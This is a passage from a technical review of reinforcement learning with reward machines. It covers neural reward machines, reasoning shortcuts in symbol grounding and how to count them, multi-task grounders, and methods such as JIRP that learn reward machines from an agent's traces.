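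The training curves for the neural reward machine lie between those of the recurrent network and the ordinary reward machine, and close to the latter. The two machines end up with almost the same reward in the map version, but the gap is somewhat larger in the image version. The recurrent network generally does much worse. It often settles early on a mediocre policy, especially in the second class of tasks, which include something to avoid.

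This is good evidence that an agent can recover most of the benefit of a labelling function from the task description and the rewards. It is weaker evidence that neural reward machines are a better kind of memory than recurrent networks, because the recurrent agent didn't receive the task description and had to work out what to remember from rewards alone. The neural reward machine only had to learn what the symbols look like.

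The upper bound is also lower than the best that reward machines can do. The agent with the ordinary machine only added the machine state to its observations, as in Q-learning on the cross-product, which was the slowest method in Toro Icarte and colleagues' gridworlds. A2C is on-policy, so it can't learn directly from counterfactual experience. An off-policy agent with the true labels might have learned much faster, but these tests don't show how well one would do with counterfactual examples from an imperfect grounder. Those examples would contain wrong machine states and, if the machine also supplied the rewards, wrong rewards.

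### Repeated looks at the same cell

The recursion treats each reading as independent of the others, although errors on the same image repeat. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of calculation Independent Belief Updating and describes an earlier method by Umili and colleagues as similar. In the paper's example, a robot believes that a cell contains gold with probability 0.3. If it digs there twice, the calculation raises the probability that it has gold to 0.51, and after $k$ attempts to $1 - 0.7^k$. The true probability stays at 0.3, because either every attempt at that cell yields gold or none does.

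The same thing can happen in the gridworld. Suppose the grounder gives an empty cell a 0.05 probability of containing the pickaxe. After the agent crosses that cell 20 times, the machine-state estimate gives a probability of $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$ that the agent has visited the pickaxe.

In Li and colleagues' tests, this misled agents badly. The mining robot kept digging in one cell to increase its confidence. A cleaning robot often stayed in the hallway instead of entering the kitchen, while its estimated probability that the chores were done kept rising. Their best method, which trained a network to predict the machine state from the whole history, performed about as well as an agent with the true labels. However, the network needed the true machine states as training data, and those are not available here.

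Neural reward machines have some protection, because the grounder trains on the outcome of the entire recursion. A dense reward doesn't change while the agent crosses the empty cell 20 times, so an estimate that has drifted to 0.64 produces a large loss, and training lowers the 0.05. The classifiers in Li and colleagues' tests had no such correction if they learned each symbol separately. The protection is weaker with sparse rewards, and it can't remove uncertainty that comes from the environment, such as a traffic light that the agent can't see while reversing. More recently, *RM-VLM*, which gets noisy labels from a model that interprets images, changes the update itself by adding information about which symbols can be true together.

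### What the experiment made easy

Each agent learned a single task, so the 2024 results don't show whether a grounder trained on one task would work in another. Training on a task gives a grounder little signal for recognizing symbols that the task doesn't mention. In "visit $a$ and $b$", for instance, the agent gets the same rewards whether it steps on the gem or on an empty cell.

The layout was also fixed, so the grounder could memorise a symbol for each position, which may be why coordinates worked as well as images. Pannacci and colleagues later trained one grounder on many tasks with changing layouts, and it performed nearly as well as the true labels without dense rewards.

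Both papers assume that exactly one symbol is true at each step. Pannacci and colleagues point out that this doesn't limit the tasks in principle, because a designer can define a new symbol for every combination of symbols. In practice, each combination would need its own table in the transition tensor, and the grounder would have to learn it as an unrelated class, even if examples were rare.

The dense reward has a more basic difficulty: to compute it, the environment has to track the true machine state at every step, which requires a correct labelling function. The simulator in the experiments had one, but the agent had no access to it. A designer whose reward depends on detecting when the agent reaches the pickaxe could usually give the agent the same detector and use an ordinary reward machine.

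The method makes more sense if the detector is available only during training, for example from extra sensors in a laboratory. After training, the agent can track the task from its own observations without any rewards. Li and colleagues similarly assume that true rewards are available during training but not in use. A person could also provide the rewards by watching the agent. But judging whether a job is finished is much easier than tracking progress at every step, so a person can most easily provide sparse rewards, from which a single-task grounder learns least.

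Designers may also be able to avoid the problem by using a ready-made model to recognise the symbols. Li and colleagues gave OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4o images of their driving gridworld and written descriptions of the symbols. Without any training on that environment, it was nearly as effective as a classifier trained on true labels. This approach requires symbols that someone can describe and a model can recognise. It wouldn't help in the map version of the gridworld, where an agent can only find out which coordinates belong to the pickaxe by going there and seeing what happens to the reward.

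## When rewards cannot tell symbols apart, and how many tasks help

Even an agent that visits every cell and watches the reward may not learn which cell holds the pickaxe. In the task "visit the pickaxe, the lava and the door in any order", the first visit to any of the three earns the same reward. A grounder that swaps the names "pickaxe" and "door" therefore predicts every reward correctly, and more training on this task won't correct it.

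This is a reasoning shortcut. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car with the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". A network trained only on whether the car should stop can classify pedestrians as red lights, and the car will still stop every time it should. But if a new rule lets the car proceed in an emergency as long as there is no pedestrian, the network will still classify a pedestrian as a red light, and in an emergency the car will drive on.

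### Counting the renamings that fit

Umili and colleagues define a shortcut as a renaming of the symbols, $\alpha : P \to P$, that changes at least one of them. When the true symbol is $p$, the grounder reports $\alpha(p)$. They adapt a formula from Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, that counts the renamings that fit a dataset $D$:

$$\#RS(\phi, D, sg^*) = \sum_{\alpha} \mathbf{1}\big\{\phi(\alpha(sg^*(d))) = \phi(sg^*(d)) \text{ for every } d \in D\big\}$$

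Here $\phi$ is the task's machine, $sg^*$ is the true labelling function and $d$ is a recorded sequence of observations. The count is the number of renamings for which the machine outputs the same rewards as it does for the true symbols on all the data. It includes the correct renaming, which leaves every symbol unchanged, so a count of 1 means there are no shortcuts.

Some shortcuts disappear with more data. A grounder that would label the door "empty" makes no errors if the agent has never reached the door, but it makes one the first time a visit to the door earns a reward. An unremovable reasoning shortcut is one that remains even if the data include every possible sequence of symbols. These shortcuts depend only on the task, so a designer can count them without knowing the labelling function.

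Each of the five symbols (pickaxe, lava, door, gem and empty) can map to any of the five, which gives $5^5 = 3{,}125$ maps. In the any-order task, the dense reward rises the first time the agent visits each of three items, the pickaxe, the lava and the door. Each item must therefore map to one of those three names, and no two can share a name because the reward has to rise again for each new item. This leaves $3 \times 2 \times 1 = 6$ ways to name them. The gem and the empty cell never raise the reward, so each can map to "gem" or "empty", which gives $2 \times 2 = 4$ ways. Altogether, $6 \times 4 = 24$ maps fit every reward.

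In the task "pickaxe, then lava", only the pickaxe moves the machine out of its first state, and only the lava completes the task after that, so both must keep their names. The door, the gem and the empty cell do nothing in this task, so each can take any of those three names, and $3^3 = 27$ maps fit.

If one grounder has to fit episodes of both tasks, only the maps that work for both survive:

| True symbol | Possible names, any-order task | Possible names, "pickaxe, then lava" | Possible names, both tasks |
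|---|---|---|---|
| pickaxe | pickaxe, lava, door | pickaxe | pickaxe |
| lava | pickaxe, lava, door | lava | lava |
| door | pickaxe, lava, door | door, gem, empty | door |
| gem | gem, empty | door, gem, empty | gem, empty |
| empty | gem, empty | door, gem, empty | gem, empty |
| Number of maps | 24 (the three items need different names) | 27 | 4 |

The two tasks together identify the door, although neither does so alone. Neither task involves the gem, so the grounder can still confuse it with an empty cell. Adding the task "visit the gem" forces the grounder to map the gem to "gem" and the empty cell to something else, which leaves only the correct map.

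### Which combinations of tasks help

Marconato and colleagues explain in their 2025 overview that training on several tasks is equivalent to training on one task that combines all their rules. The example fits this, since combining "visit all three" with "pickaxe, then lava" gives "pickaxe, then lava, and the door at any time", which also allows four maps.

Each episode has to be paired with its task's formula. Suppose the system trains on "visit the pickaxe" and "visit the gem". With the correct formulas, a grounder that swaps the two names predicts the rewards wrongly in both tasks, but if the formulas were swapped too, it would predict all the rewards correctly.

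More tasks don't always help. Marconato and colleagues show this with a network that learns to read handwritten digits from the sums of pairs. Some wrong readings still fit their small dataset if the network's second task is to tell whether the first digit is larger, but only the correct reading fits if the second task is to predict the product. In the gridworld, adding "visit the pickaxe and the lava in any order" to the original any-order task leaves eight maps, half of which swap the pickaxe and the lava. Extra tasks can't separate two symbols that have the same role in every task. Marconato and colleagues consider constructing helpful tasks efficiently an open problem.

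A designer might test for shortcuts by swapping each pair of symbols and checking whether the tasks change. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) prove that passing such a test is necessary but not sufficient for ruling out shortcuts. Suppose an agent earns a reward whenever it goes from the pickaxe to the lava, from the lava to the door, or from the door to the pickaxe, starting anywhere. Swapping any two names reverses the direction of the circuit, so the rewards no longer fit. But renaming the pickaxe "lava", the lava "door" and the door "pickaxe" preserves the direction, so every reward still fits.

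Labels are the more direct remedy. In the gridworld example, where four maps remain, one labelled image of the gem would rule out two, and a labelled image of an empty cell would then leave only the correct map. The gem task has the same effect as both labels, because its rewards also reveal which cells aren't the gem.

Dense rewards, by contrast, don't reduce either count in the example. Suppose the any-order task gives a reward only at the end. An episode that visits all three items must still complete the task after renaming, so the three items must take the three item names in some order. An episode that visits two of them and the gem must not complete it, so the gem can't take the remaining name. The same 24 maps remain, and a similar argument gives 27 for "pickaxe, then lava". Dense rewards instead change how much data the grounder needs to rule out the other maps.

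These counts also assume that the grounder renames each symbol the same way everywhere, but on a fixed map it could label some empty cells "gem" and others "empty". With one cell per item on a 5×5 grid, 22 cells have no effect on the any-order task, so over 25 million cell labellings fit the task's rewards.

### When a shortcut does harm

The grounder in the workshop paper could confuse the gem with the pickaxe without harming the policy. Likewise, no unremovable shortcut harms the policy on the task it comes from. Half of the 24 maps give the gem and the empty cell the same name, so Marconato and colleagues aren't quite right that the shortcuts in these single tasks only rename symbols and don't merge them. But these maps merge only symbols that have the same role, so they don't harm the policy either.

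This error becomes harmful when someone reuses the grounder for a new task. Suppose the grounder has learned the any-order task with "pickaxe" and "lava" swapped, and the agent is now told to "reach the pickaxe without touching lava". An agent that relies on this grounder will go to the lava. Testing the grounder's reward predictions on the old task would not reveal the swap, because they could all be correct.

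### Finding the shortcuts automatically

The obvious way to find every unremovable shortcut is to take each of the 3,125 maps and check whether renaming leaves the task equivalent. Umili and colleagues wrote a faster algorithm, which tests each map on short sequences first and makes them longer only where necessary:

1. Every map starts with all sequences of one symbol.
2. The algorithm runs the machine on each sequence and on its renamed version. If any rewards differ, it discards the map. Longer sequences can't rescue a map that has failed on a short one.
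3. It extends the sequences of the surviving maps by one symbol and repeats the test.
4. It stops extending a sequence once both versions have reached states that the machine can never leave, because the rewards can't change after that.
5. It also doesn't add a symbol that leaves the machine's state unchanged in both versions, because such a symbol makes no difference to what follows.
6. When a map has no sequences left to extend, it has passed every test and is either a shortcut or the correct map.

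For "pickaxe, then lava", sequences of one symbol show that only the pickaxe may map to "pickaxe". This cuts the 3,125 maps to $4^4 = 256$. With sequences of two symbols, the algorithm can test what happens after the pickaxe. The lava must then map to "lava" and nothing else may, which leaves the final 27.

Here are the algorithm's counts for the eight tasks from the 2024 experiments. The five symbols are $a$, $b$, $c$, $d$ and "empty", and the last column follows from the same reasoning as above:

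| Task | Maps that fit | Symbols the rewards can't separate |
|---|---|---|
| visit $a$ and $b$ | 54 | $a$ and $b$; $c$, $d$ and empty |
| visit $a$, $b$ and $c$ | 24 | $a$, $b$ and $c$; $d$ and empty |
| visit $a$, then $b$ | 27 | $c$, $d$ and empty |
| visit $a$, then $b$, and $c$ at any time | 4 | $d$ and empty |
| visit $a$ and $b$, avoid $c$ | 8 | $a$ and $b$; $d$ and empty |
| visit $a$ and $b$, avoid $c$ and $d$ | 8 | $a$ and $b$; $c$ and $d$ |
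| visit $a$, then $b$, avoid $c$ | 4 | $d$ and empty |
| visit $a$, then $b$, avoid $c$ and $d$ | 4 | $c$ and $d$ |

The averages and running times for the two classes of task were:

| Class | Average number of maps that fit | New algorithm | Brute force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: visits only | 27.3 | 0.6 seconds | 434.6 seconds |
| 2: visits and avoidance | 6 | 0.2 seconds | 399.7 seconds |

More complicated tasks tend to have fewer shortcuts because more of their symbols affect the reward in distinct ways. A more complicated task can therefore make the policy harder to learn but the symbol grounding easier to learn.

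Umili and colleagues call these numbers relatively low, since even 54 is under 2% of all the maps. The 2025 overview, which Umili co-wrote, describes the same results as an extremely high number of shortcuts. Any count above 1 is a problem for someone who wants to reuse the grounder, because the rewards don't distinguish the correct map from the others.

The thousandfold speedup partly reflects a slow baseline. Once the task is an automaton, a program can track pairs of states, one for the true sequence and one for the renamed sequence, and look for a pair with different rewards. An eight-state machine has at most 64 pairs, so with five symbols this takes at most 320 steps per map and a million steps for all the maps. This method also works for machines with loops, where the published stopping rules don't guarantee that the algorithm terminates. For example, if a machine alternates between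 "even" and "odd" with each visit to $a$, repeated visits keep changing its state, so the published algorithm keeps extending the sequence forever.

The number of maps is a bigger obstacle, since ten symbols allow ten billion maps. Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether only the correct map fits a set of logical constraints is coNP-complete in general, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Marconato and colleagues describe `countrss`, a tool that estimates the number of shortcuts instead of checking every map.

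### An earlier agent that never names its symbols

The intersection argument suggests training one grounder on many tasks. Before anyone did this with reward machines, *Encoding formulas as deep networks* (Kuo, Katz and Barbu, 2020) trained an agent on thousands of formulas without a labelling function or an explicit grounder.

Their agent has a small recurrent network for each symbol and each operator. For a new formula, it connects copies of these networks in the shape of the formula's tree. At each step, every network passes information about its previous state down to the networks below it and about its new state up to the one above. The top network determines the next action. All formulas share the same "gem" and "eventually" networks, so the agent can assemble a network for a formula it has never seen.

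During training, the rewards came from an automaton that the agent couldn't observe. The agent received 1 for satisfying the formula, $-1$ for violating it and 0.1 for other permitted steps. The 0.1 reward shrank while the automaton stayed in the same state.

Kuo and colleagues tested the agent in a version of the crafting gridworld with 4,000 formulas in each set:

| Formulas | Full agent | Agent that doesn't receive the formula |
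|---|---|---|
| seen in training | 73% | 43% |
| new, of similar length | 67% | 48% |
| new, 10–15 symbols and operators | 52% | 38% |
| new, 15–20 symbols and operators | 57% | 31% |

The agent generalised to new formulas, but many of them were easy to satisfy by accident, as the last column shows. Kuo and colleagues also gave the agent its distance to each target, which contains a lot of information about where a symbol is true.

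Umili and colleagues point out two other differences from neural reward machines. Kuo and colleagues' networks learn internal states that a person can't interpret, so the agent never produces a list of symbols that someone could check. The method also offers no benefit when there is only one task to learn.

### One grounder for 10,000 formulas

Pannacci and colleagues combine an explicit grounder with LTL2Action, the method whose policy takes the remaining formula as input. At each step, the grounder picks the most likely symbol for the current image, and the agent uses that symbol to progress the formula. One network encodes the updated formula, another encodes the image, and the policy uses both encodings to choose an action. They train the policy with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an on-policy method.

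Formula progression needs a definite symbol, so gradients can't pass through it. The grounder therefore trains separately, on stored episodes. For each episode, the system loads the automaton for its formula into a neural reward machine. Every formula has its own machine, but all the machines share one grounder, which learns from errors in the predicted rewards, as in the single-task version.

The reward is 1 for success, $-1$ for an irreversible failure and 0 otherwise, so most steps provide little information. The system stores every episode that contains a nonzero reward. It also stores an episode whose rewards are all 0 if the grounder's symbols indicated success or failure. For example, if the grounder labels an empty cell as the door and the symbols then indicate that the task is complete, the missing reward shows that at least one symbol was wrong.

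Umili and colleagues needed dense rewards to train a grounder on a single task. Pannacci and colleagues did not, perhaps partly because their training set included short formulas. In the task $\neg\text{lava}\,\mathsf{U}\,\text{egg}$, the step that earns 1 must show the egg and the step that earns $-1$ must show the lava, so a sparse reward is as informative as a dense one. Once the grounder recognises some symbols, longer tasks also become more informative, because each reward has fewer possible explanations.

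The intersection argument shows how few tasks the grounder might need. If we count the empty cell, there are six symbols and $6^6 = 46{,}656$ maps:

| Formulas in the training set | Maps that fit |
|---|---|
| $\neg\text{lava}\,\mathsf{U}\,\text{egg}$ | 256 |
| the same, plus $\neg\text{door}\,\mathsf{U}\,\text{apple}$ | 4 |
| the same two, plus $\neg\text{lava}\,\mathsf{U}\,\text{pickaxe}$ | 1 |

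With three well-chosen formulas, no unremovable shortcuts remain. Most of the 10,000 formulas are therefore more important for training the policy, which has to learn to follow formulas it hasn't seen, than for telling symbols apart.

### Results on the Minecraft-like grid

Pannacci and colleagues compared their agent with Kuo and colleagues' method and with LTL2Action using the true labels, which serves as an upper bound. The table gives the average return over five random seeds with 1,000 test episodes each, and the discounted return in brackets:

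| Tasks | Learned grounder | Kuo and colleagues' method | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel sequences, same size as in training | 1.000 (0.488) | 0.951 (0.170) | 1.000 (0.486) |
| Parallel sequences of 15 steps | 0.999 (0.039) | 0.430 (0.001) | 0.999 (0.038) |
| 12 parallel sequences | 1.000 (0.194) | 0.842 (0.048) | 1.000 (0.194) |
| Avoidance, same size as in training | 0.990 (0.680) | 0.031 (0.022) | 0.992 (0.682) |
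| Avoidance, sequences of 5 steps | 0.767 (0.223) | −0.016 (−0.012) | 0.745 (0.214) |
| Avoidance, 3 sequences | 0.962 (0.508) | −0.012 (−0.009) | 0.964 (0.513) |

The agent with the learned grounder did about as well as the agent with the true labels in every row. Its return fell to 0.767 on the longer avoidance tasks, but the agent with the true labels did no better, so the grounder can't be the cause. The gap of 0.022 in favour of the learned grounder is probably due to chance.

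The discounted returns show how quickly the agents finished. With a discount factor of 0.94, the return of 0.488 on parallel sequences of the training size corresponds to a success after about 12 steps. Kuo and colleagues' method usually succeeded on these tasks too, but its discounted return corresponds to about 28 steps per success.

The grounder converged within a million frames, or 5% of the training run. It learned faster and more consistently on the avoidance tasks than on the parallel sequences. Failing an avoidance task earns $-1$, which provides information, whereas a parallel sequence gives a reward only when the agent completes the whole formula.

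Pannacci and colleagues compare two complete systems, theirs and Kuo and colleagues', so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of an explicit grounder. They pretrained their own formula encoder and describe no pretraining for the other method. Their tasks also involve much longer sequences than that method was designed for, and their three-valued reward function gives no small rewards for permitted steps.

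The experiments also don't measure how much adding tasks helps. Pannacci and colleagues did not train the grounder on one formula, or on ten, to see where it starts to fail with sparse rewards. The case for many tasks rests on the counting argument and on the contrast with the single-task experiments, which used a different grid and learning algorithm.

### Coloured zones on a continuous plane

The second environment, FlatWorld, is a flat continuous area with coloured circular zones. The agent observes it as an image and controls its velocity. A symbol is true while the agent is inside the zone of that colour, and the zones move to new places every episode. The tasks are much shorter than on the grid. The agent trains on one sequence at a time, of up to three steps for plain visits and up to two for avoidance. The average returns were:

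| Tasks | Learned grounder | Kuo and colleagues' method | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits, same size as in training | 0.999 | 0.903 | 0.999 |
| Visits, 4 steps | 0.991 | 0.805 | 0.998 |
| Visits, 2 sequences | 0.930 | 0.138 | 0.983 |
| Avoidance, same size as in training | −0.008 | −0.012 | 0.002 |
| Avoidance, 3 steps | −0.207 | −0.250 | −0.175 |
| Avoidance, 2 sequences | −0.185 | −0.299 | −0.152 |

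On the visit tasks, the grounder passed 95% accuracy but never reached 100%, because it's hard to see from an image whether the agent is just inside or just outside a zone. These errors matter more when the task has more parts. If the grounder places the agent in a zone slightly too early, progression removes that zone from the formula, and the agent leaves without having entered it and has no reason to go back. This may explain why the learned grounder fell further behind the true labels on two sequences (0.930 against 0.983).

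Every method failed at avoidance, even with the true labels, so the difficulty is in learning the policy. A continuous agent can learn avoidance, as DeepLTL did in ZoneEnv, although its robot had distance sensors instead of images.

The grounder still passed 95% accuracy on these tasks, probably because the agent both succeeded and failed, and both outcomes provide information about the symbols. On tasks of the training size, the agent's average return was almost 0, but its discounted return was −0.059. An agent that always ran out of time would score 0 on both, so this agent must have succeeded and failed about equally often, with the failures coming sooner. A grounder can therefore learn from a policy that performs poorly at the task.

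### Conditions for the method to work

The agent has to know the formula for every episode, during and after training. New tasks must also use the same symbols in an environment that looks and behaves the same. If someone added a shield to the grid, the grounder would have no class for it.

The grounder still assumes that exactly one symbol is true at a time, so Pannacci and colleagues kept the zones in FlatWorld from overlapping. The symbols in both environments also depend only on the agent's location.

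Finally, the grounder can train only on formulas whose automaton is small enough. With six symbols and up to 1,296 combinations of progress, a full transition tensor for the largest training tasks would have $6 \times 1{,}296^2$ entries, or about 10 million. The tensor for the test tasks with twelve sequences would be too large to store, so the grounder can't learn from those tasks even though the agent can attempt them.

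Pannacci and colleagues suggest training the grounder directly on the formula, without an automaton, by using fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. *Time to Reason* (2026) applies fuzzy semantics for LTLf to a closely related problem that has no agent. A network must learn which symbol each image shows from sequences of images, with each sequence labelled only by whether it satisfies the formula.

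## Learning the machine from experience

Pannacci and colleagues' grounder learns to recognise the symbols, but someone still has to write a formula for every task. In the opposite case, the agent recognises wood and toolsheds but doesn't know which events earn the reward, so it has to infer the reward machine from its own traces and rewards.

### Guessing a machine and correcting it

*Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method for this called JIRP. The agent keeps a hypothesis, its current guess at the reward machine, and uses QRM to learn a policy for it. After each episode, the agent compares the rewards it received with those the hypothesis predicted. If any differ, the episode is a counterexample, and the agent stores its labels and rewards. The agent then finds the smallest machine that fits all the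 stored counterexamples, which becomes its new hypothesis.

In the plank task in the three-cell corridor, the first hypothesis might have one state and always output 0, which is correct for every failed episode. If the agent then happens to go left, right, right, the labels are `wood`, empty, `toolshed` and the rewards are 0, 0, 1, so the hypothesis is wrong about the last step. The smallest machine that fits this counterexample still has one state, and it outputs 1 for `toolshed` and 0 for everything else.

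An agent that believes this new hypothesis goes straight to the toolshed and gets 0 instead of the predicted 1. The same label has now earned 1 in one episode and 0 in another, so no one-state machine fits both. Here are two machines with two states that do:

| Machine and state | On `wood` | On an empty label | On `toolshed` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct machine, state 0 | go to 1 | stay in 0 | stay in 0, reward 0 |
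| Correct machine, state 1 | stay in 1 | stay in 1 | reward 1, episode ends |
| Odd machine, state 0 | stay in 0 | go to 1 | go to 1, reward 0 |
| Odd machine, state 1 | go to 0 | go to 0 | reward 1, episode ends |

If every move takes the agent to a neighbouring cell, no further episode in the corridor can show that the odd machine is wrong. The agent always passes through the empty middle cell after visiting an item. This leaves the odd machine in state 1 if the item was wood and in state 0 if it was the toolshed, so its predictions are always right. On a map with an empty cell between the start and the toolshed, the odd machine would wrongly predict a reward for walking directly to the toolshed.

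Xu and colleagues prove that the learned machine eventually agrees with the true one on every label sequence that the environment can produce. In their test with a simulated car, the learned machine looked different from the true one but agreed with it on all of these sequences. The difference doesn't affect the policy, but it matters to anyone who wants to read the machine or use it on another map.

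### Why the smallest machine

Without the requirement to find the smallest machine, the agent could add new states for every counterexample and never generalise. The convergence proof also depends on this requirement. Each new hypothesis fits all the earlier counterexamples and one more, so the agent never returns to an old hypothesis, and the hypotheses never get smaller. They also never get larger than the true machine, because the true machine fits every counterexample. Only finitely many machines are that size or smaller, so the agent must eventually stop revising.

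The proof also requires episodes of at least $2^{|S|+1}(m+1) - 1$ steps, where $m$ is the number of states in the true machine. This minimum is 47 for the corridor and has more than 130 digits for the 21×21 crafting grid in the experiments. Xu and colleagues used 400-step episodes, so the guarantee didn't cover their tests.

Finding the smallest machine is also hard, because deciding whether some machine with at most $k$ states fits the data is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. One approach is to have a logic solver check $k = 1$, then $k = 2$, and so on until a machine fits. In their experiments, Xu and colleagues used a faster method that builds a tree with a state for every prefix of a stored trace, then merges states as long as the rewards still fit. This method may miss the smallest machine, so the guarantee no longer holds either.

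JIRP still learned optimal policies for four crafting tasks within 400,000 steps. A hierarchical learner and a Q-learner that remembered which labels had occurred reached only half the optimal reward in 600,000 steps. However, the Q-learner's memory was too limited for two of the tasks. To make a bow, for example, the agent had to visit the workbench, get wood, return to the workbench and then use the factory. The Q-learner's record was the same before and after the second workbench visit.

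### When the right rewards aren't enough

A reward machine that predicts every reward can still be useless as a memory if the agent can't see the whole environment. In *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues describe an agent that presses a button to make a cookie appear in one of two rooms. The agent sees only the room it is in and gets a reward of 1 for eating the cookie. A one-state machine that outputs 1 for "ate a cookie" predicts every reward correctly, but it doesn't record that the agent has already found one room empty.

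They therefore searched for machines that predict the next label instead of the reward. Let $N_{u,l}$ be the set of labels that come right after label $l$ in machine state $u$ in the recorded traces. The search minimises the sum of $\ln |N_{u,l}|$ over all recorded steps. If the machine's state encodes that the red room was empty, only one outcome is possible when the agent enters the blue room, and that step adds $\ln 1 = 0$ to the sum. A one-state machine has to allow for both a cookie and no cookie, so the same step adds $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

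Agents with these machines came close to optimal in two of three small gridworlds, while agents with recurrent networks made little progress in any of them. The recurrent agents received the same labels, so the labels alone don't explain the difference.

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues (2021) used inductive logic programming, which searches for a short set of logical rules that explains the examples. As Toro Icarte and colleagues noted, the early methods for learning machines all assumed a correct labelling function. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* extends the inductive logic programming method to noisy labels.

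### Replacing labels with ranges of coordinates

Krug and Neider use JIRP's loop of hypotheses and counterexamples to learn their symbolic reward machines, which need no labelling function. In the version that requires the least input from the designer, the condition on each edge starts as a template with blanks, such as "$x$ is at least __ and less than __". A solver fills in the blanks and chooses the transitions and rewards, using as few states as possible. The designer still chooses the form of the conditions and how many conditions each state may have.

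In a discrete office grid, the agent learned optimal policies. For the task the paper examines in detail, the learned machine was equivalent to the true one wherever the agent could go. In a continuous version, some of the learned boundaries were off by up to about 0.002 of a cell, and the policies were good but not optimal. The three stages of this task had different rewards (1, 2 and 10), which gave the agent some help.

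A person can read these conditions because $x$ and $y$ already have a meaning. A 64×64 colour image consists of 12,288 numbers, and a range for each wouldn't usefully describe a pickaxe.

### Learning the symbols and the machine together

For images, Dewidar and Umili make every part of a neural reward machine trainable. Their Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machine has three sets of parameters: $\theta_t$ for the transitions, $\theta_r$ for the rewards and $\theta_{sg}$ for the grounder. A softmax with temperature $\tau$ turns each into probabilities:

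$$M_t = \mathrm{softmax}(\theta_t/\tau), \qquad M_r = \mathrm{softmax}(\theta_r/\tau), \qquad p^{(t)} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(sg(s^{(t)};\theta_{sg})/\tau\big)$$

The rest works as it does when the machine is known, except that gradient descent now adjusts all three sets of parameters.

Suppose an agent gets a reward after two steps, and the model has five symbols and five machine states. Each step can have any of five symbols and five next states, so there are $25^2 = 625$ ways to reach the end of the episode. In one of them, the first image shows symbol 3, which moves the machine from state 0 to state 1, and the second shows symbol 5, which moves it to state 2. The predicted probability of the reward is a sum over all 625. Gradient descent strengthens the ones that already predict the reward best. At the start, that depends on the random initial parameters, so whether the pickaxe becomes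 symbol 3 or symbol 5 is a matter of chance.

The temperature is meant to make the learned machine nearly deterministic, which is important for long tasks. If a machine should stay in one state but does so with probability only 0.95 per step, the chance that it stays there for 30 steps is about 0.21. But Dewidar and Umili used a fixed temperature of 0.5, which just doubles all the scores. The model can represent exactly the same machines at a temperature of 1, so this setting sharpens the probabilities early in training but does not guarantee that the final machine is nearly deterministic.

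### What the experiments found

The tests reused the coordinate and image gridworlds and the eight formulas from the earlier work on neural reward machines. All agents learned with A2C. Dewidar and Umili compared models with 5 and 30 machine states against an LSTM, using five random seeds for each task.

The learned machines generally earned more reward than the LSTM, especially on tasks with something to avoid. Dewidar and Umili attribute this to the immediate penalty for a violation, which makes clear which observation caused it. The baseline may also account for part of the advantage, since the recurrent agent in the earlier experiments often got stuck on these tasks. Dewidar and Umili didn't test an agent that already knew the machine, so the results don't show how much reward the agent loses by having to learn it.

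The number of machine states made surprisingly little difference. "Visit $a$, $b$ and $c$ in any order" needs eight states, and "visit $a$, then $b$, and $c$ at any time" needs six, so no deterministic machine with five states can represent either task. The five-state model may have stored extra information in its probabilities. It may also not have needed the full machine, because an agent on a fixed map can always take the same route and track its progress with only four states. High reward is therefore weak evidence that the system has learned the task's true machine.

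### When rewards train a recurrent memory

To interpret the comparison with the LSTM, it helps to know when rewards alone can teach a recurrent network what to remember. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, tested this on a grid with an invisible path. A step off the path sends the agent back to the start, so it has to remember the path from its failed attempts. They kept the reward for reaching the goal and varied the extra rewards. These are the success rates for an LSTM and two newer kinds of memory network:

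| Memory | No extra reward | Extra reward for progress along the path | Extra reward for re-entering known cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 14% | 26% | 6% |
| Mamba-2 | 20% | 44% | 2% |
| RetNet | 16% | 75% | 7% |

The two kinds of extra reward were equally frequent, but only the reward for progress helped. Malegaonkar and colleagues use a reward machine to explain the problem. A one-state machine that outputs 1 at the goal predicts the original reward perfectly without storing the path, just like the one-state cookie machine. A bonus for visiting new places didn't make up for this in the LSTM, whose success rate rose only from 14% to 17%, while RetNet's rose from 16% to 56%.

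In another test, the agent had to repeat ten symbols in reverse order. The LSTM succeeded 91% of the time, whether it earned a reward for each correct symbol or only at the end. Any machine that predicts this reward has to store the whole sequence.

Dewidar and Umili's tasks are more like the ten-symbol test, because their rewards depend on which items the agent has visited. These rewards should therefore be able to train an LSTM's memory, so the LSTM's weaker results need another explanation, possibly the training method. The learnable machine trains directly on predicting rewards, while an LSTM in A2C normally learns what to store only through updates to the policy and the value estimates. An LSTM that also trained on predicting rewards would be a fairer baseline, and comparing the two would show how much of the gain comes from the machine's structure.

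### How much prior knowledge remains

Dewidar and Umili set the number of symbols in their experiments to five, the true number, and they acknowledge that this is unrealistic. The experiments therefore relied on some prior knowledge, although they describe their method as "removing any reliance on prior knowledge". A model with too few symbols would have to treat different items as the same. Extra symbols would probably do less harm, since the model could leave them unused or give two of them the same meaning.

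The system reads the possible reward values from experience. This works if there are only a few values, but not if the reward varies continuously, like the running robot's. The model also can't predict a value that the agent has never received, such as the reward for a task it hasn't yet finished.

The reward may contain the most knowledge. Dewidar and Umili say they replicated the earlier experiments, which used dense rewards. If their rewards were also dense, the agent had no prior knowledge, but the designer still needed both the labelling function and the machine to compute the rewards.

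### Symbols without names

When the designer writes the machine, the word "pickaxe" in the formula gives the symbol its meaning, although reasoning shortcuts can still link the symbol to the wrong item. A fully learned machine has only numbered symbols. If it has five symbols and five states, the symbols can be numbered in $5! = 120$ ways and the four states other than the initial one in $4! = 24$ ways. The machine can therefore be numbered in 2,880 ways, all of which predict exactly the same rewards.

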